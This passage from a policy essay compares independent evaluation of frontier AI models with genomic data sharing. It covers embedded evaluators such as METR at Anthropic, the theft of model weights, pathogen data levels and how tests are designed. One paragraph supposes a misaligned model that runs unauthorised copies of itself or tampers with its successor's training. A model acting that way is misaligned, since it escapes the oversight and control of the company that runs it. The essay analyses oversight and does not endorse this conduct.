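If a neutral party hosted the model, the company would not see an evaluator's tests before she ran them, and could not end her access because it disliked the results. But a host holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target for thieves. It would also have to limit what evaluators could take away, since enough internal signals might let someone reconstruct part of a model. Evaluators would still miss some risks unless the company also supplied the filters and agent software it uses with the model.

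A public archive would do best to start with retired models, which are worth less to a thief or a competitor and which researchers need to check old results. The hardware is already available. A trillion-parameter model stored at the usual precision takes up about 2 terabytes and would fit on about two dozen of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips. Getting a company to hand over the weights is harder, and neither the EU Code of Practice nor the White House accord requires it.

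## Where the comparison with genomics breaks down

Governments paid for a second copy of the human genome, but they can't get a second copy of a closed AI model unless its developer agrees to provide one. AI companies also have more at stake in what outsiders find, thieves and criminals can do more harm with a model than with a genome archive, and models go out of date much faster than DNA sequences.

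### Nobody can rebuild a closed model

Celera lost control of human gene sequences because the public project could sequence the same genes from other people's DNA. Human genomes are so alike that either version would do for most research. A frontier model has no natural original to copy. It comes from one company's training run on data the company has not published, and another laboratory with the same budget would end up with a different model. A public project could not reproduce Claude, though it might build a good model of its own.

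Myriad is a better precedent than Celera for a closed AI model, but a less encouraging one, because Myriad's competitors could not rebuild its database even though they could sequence the BRCA genes.

The best reply is that open-weight models can stand in for closed ones. The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, while some of the genes Celera sequenced stayed out of the public databases for a year or two. How well an open model can substitute for a closed one depends on what an evaluator wants to know.

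Open-weight models work well for testing general methods. For example, researchers have used them to show that a little fine-tuning can undo "unlearning". A company that claims its closed model is immune to this should have to explain why.

Researchers who rely on open-weight models get late answers to questions about a given level of ability. Suppose a team wants to know whether models that can complete a full day's programming work also help beginners write malware. If an open-weight model reaches that level six months after a closed one, the team can study it thoroughly, but the public will already have been using the closed model for six months. The company that built the closed model may also have been using a stronger one internally.

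Open-weight models are little help in answering questions about a particular model or company. A hidden goal in one closed model may not exist in any other. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Those procedures determine whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. A university group could use a downloaded model to show that such behaviour is possible, but not to find out whether OpenAI's staff would notice it.

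### AI companies have a stake in the findings

An AI company may have to delay a product or answer to a regulator when an evaluator finds a harmful ability in its model, whereas NIH's reputation does not suffer when a scientist finds a harmful variant in dbGaP.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. American regulators station these examiners inside the largest banks, where they read internal records and question staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this practice in support of embedded evaluators.

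*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it won't, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. The table shows how much the two roles differ.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A government regulator | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
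| Basis for their access | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| If the company ignores a finding | The regulator can order changes or impose penalties | METR can publish its criticism |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing, because examination reports are confidential | METR's report, after any redactions |

Gyges also objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

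The argument about free use is the weakest of these. Evaluators have to use a model to test it, and METR could probably afford to pay for that use, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Social ties are a more serious problem. The field is small, and many people qualified to evaluate frontier models have friends or former colleagues who build them.

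Gyges is right about legal authority. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could release it anyway. Anthropic could also end METR's access, though this would be embarrassing so soon after promising it.

The best reply is that publicity gives METR some influence. METR can tell the public what it has found, which bank examiners normally can't do. In its November review, it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. When it criticised Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who said it was high.

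Legal authority also does not guarantee a tough examiner. Gillison (2026) reports in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* that more than half of one round of examinations by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went through an "expedited review", which makes penalties unlikely. Three people familiar with the matter said such lenient reviews were rare before the bureau's political leadership changed.

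Examiners can also grow too close to a bank without any political pressure. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that the Government Accountability Office has again raised concerns about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, which does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. METR's team at Anthropic runs a similar risk because it has no announced end date, and few people have the skills to replace it.

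A government could give evaluators a legal right of entry, which would serve the same purpose as the grant conditions that genome funders used to enforce daily release. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Unless a government acts on such a proposal, evaluators will resemble bank examiners more in where they work than in what they have the power to do.

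### Misuse and theft

Most controls on genomic data protect the people who gave their DNA. If someone steals a file from dbGaP, the harm falls mainly on those people and their relatives. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it against anyone. An AI company therefore has good reason to be stricter than a genomic archive, and the success of open release in genomics is weak evidence that releasing model weights openly would be safe.

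Biologists have started to use access controls to prevent misuse as well. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model trained on the data might learn to do.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
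| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat |
| BDL-4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms |

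Bloomfield and colleagues would let anyone use BDL-0 data without restriction. For the most dangerous levels, approved scientists would work in a secure research environment and could not remove the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. NIH already places similar restrictions on models trained on its controlled genomes, but to protect donors' privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

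There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model then did badly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues later fine-tuned it on human viruses, and its predictions improved. So withholding data seems to work only if people who want to misuse the model can't get the data elsewhere.

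The scheme could still fail because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities require data from experiments on how viruses behave. Some models can already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive. If models can learn the most dangerous abilities from sequences too, the levels would have to be redrawn, because most sequences are in the lower levels or already public.

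The proposal answers part of the objection, since it shows that controlled access can deal with misuse as well as privacy. It also suggests that companies should match restrictions to the danger of each test. Testing a model for racial bias does not require as much security as testing whether it can help design a pathogen.

A model is harder to divide into levels than an archive. An archive can move its dangerous files to a separate server, but a model's knowledge of viruses is spread through the same weights as its knowledge of cooking. Companies therefore have to restrict what each person can do with the model.

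Monitoring is also more awkward for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for unusual behaviour, such as a surge of downloads the week before someone leaves a job, and planting realistic but fake records that legitimate users would have no reason to open. An archive can do this without harming research because it has no stake in what its users discover. An AI company that watched evaluators as closely would learn which tests they were running, so it would be better for an independent host to monitor them and alert the company only to signs of theft or misuse.

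Companies also have to worry about thieves who target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator holding a copy of a closed model's weights would attract more capable attackers.

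Bank regulators also have to protect the secrets they collect. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that regulators will limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, partly by reviewing it at the bank, and will notify banks within 72 hours if data are compromised. This approach is much like a secure research environment. The risk of theft is a good reason to have evaluators work on a company's own systems, but not a good reason to deny them access.

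### Models go out of date within months

Scientists still use human sequences that the Human Genome Project released more than 20 years ago. Waiting for a dbGaP committee to approve access is annoying, but the data are just as useful afterwards. For a geneticist who will work with a data set for ten years, a three-month wait is 2.5 per cent of that time. If an AI company replaces its best model after six months, an evaluator who waits three months loses half the time in which her findings could affect how people use it.

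Even an evaluator with unusually good access can fall behind a developer's releases. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published 16 weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The review found that the July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, but it came out too late to give early warning about them.

One reply is that results remain useful after a company replaces the model studied. Companies usually build each model with many of the methods they used for the last, so a careful study of an old model gives evaluators something to compare the new one with. METR (2026), for example, drew on what it knew about earlier models and the general trend when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It found that the new model seemed to be roughly the advance that the trend predicted.

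Results from older models are a guide to newer ones only while progress is fairly steady. If a new model has a dangerous ability that earlier ones completely lacked, the old results could be falsely reassuring. Late findings are more useful for open-weight models, because people can keep running a downloaded model for as long as they like.

Speed matters much more for access to frontier AI models than it did in genomics. This is a reason to avoid slow committees, but not to avoid independent review, because companies can approve evaluators before a model is ready.

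### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that key AI companies have promised them access. Genomics offers less help with this problem. A researcher who downloads a gene sequence from GenBank already has the evidence, though she still has to interpret it. An evaluator with access to a model has no evidence until she designs and runs a test, and a poor test can produce a misleading result however deep her access is.

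In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the evaluators measured and what claims those measurements support. METR's test of Mythos 5 shows why both questions matter. Hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, METR ran it through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

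These results support a claim about what Mythos 5 can do, but METR reported that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. To do so through capability tests alone, it would need more hard tasks, not more time with the same 38. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends, weaknesses it had observed and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

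Different evaluators' results can also be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that evaluators use inconsistent methods, according to EconoTimes. She added that an agent's results depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself, so a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. To find out why, another team might need to repeat the tests, and Solaiman said this may require the model's weights.

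*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. He contrasts AI systems, which are difficult to check, with the mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced in the summer of 2026, which came with proofs that others could check. Safety evaluators have nothing as conclusive as a proof, but with common tools they could at least see whether they got the same answer. Developers can train their models on public tests, though, so evaluators would still need some private ones.

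Better tests also take money and people. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That could pay for many new tests, but Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings and no settled way to fund them.
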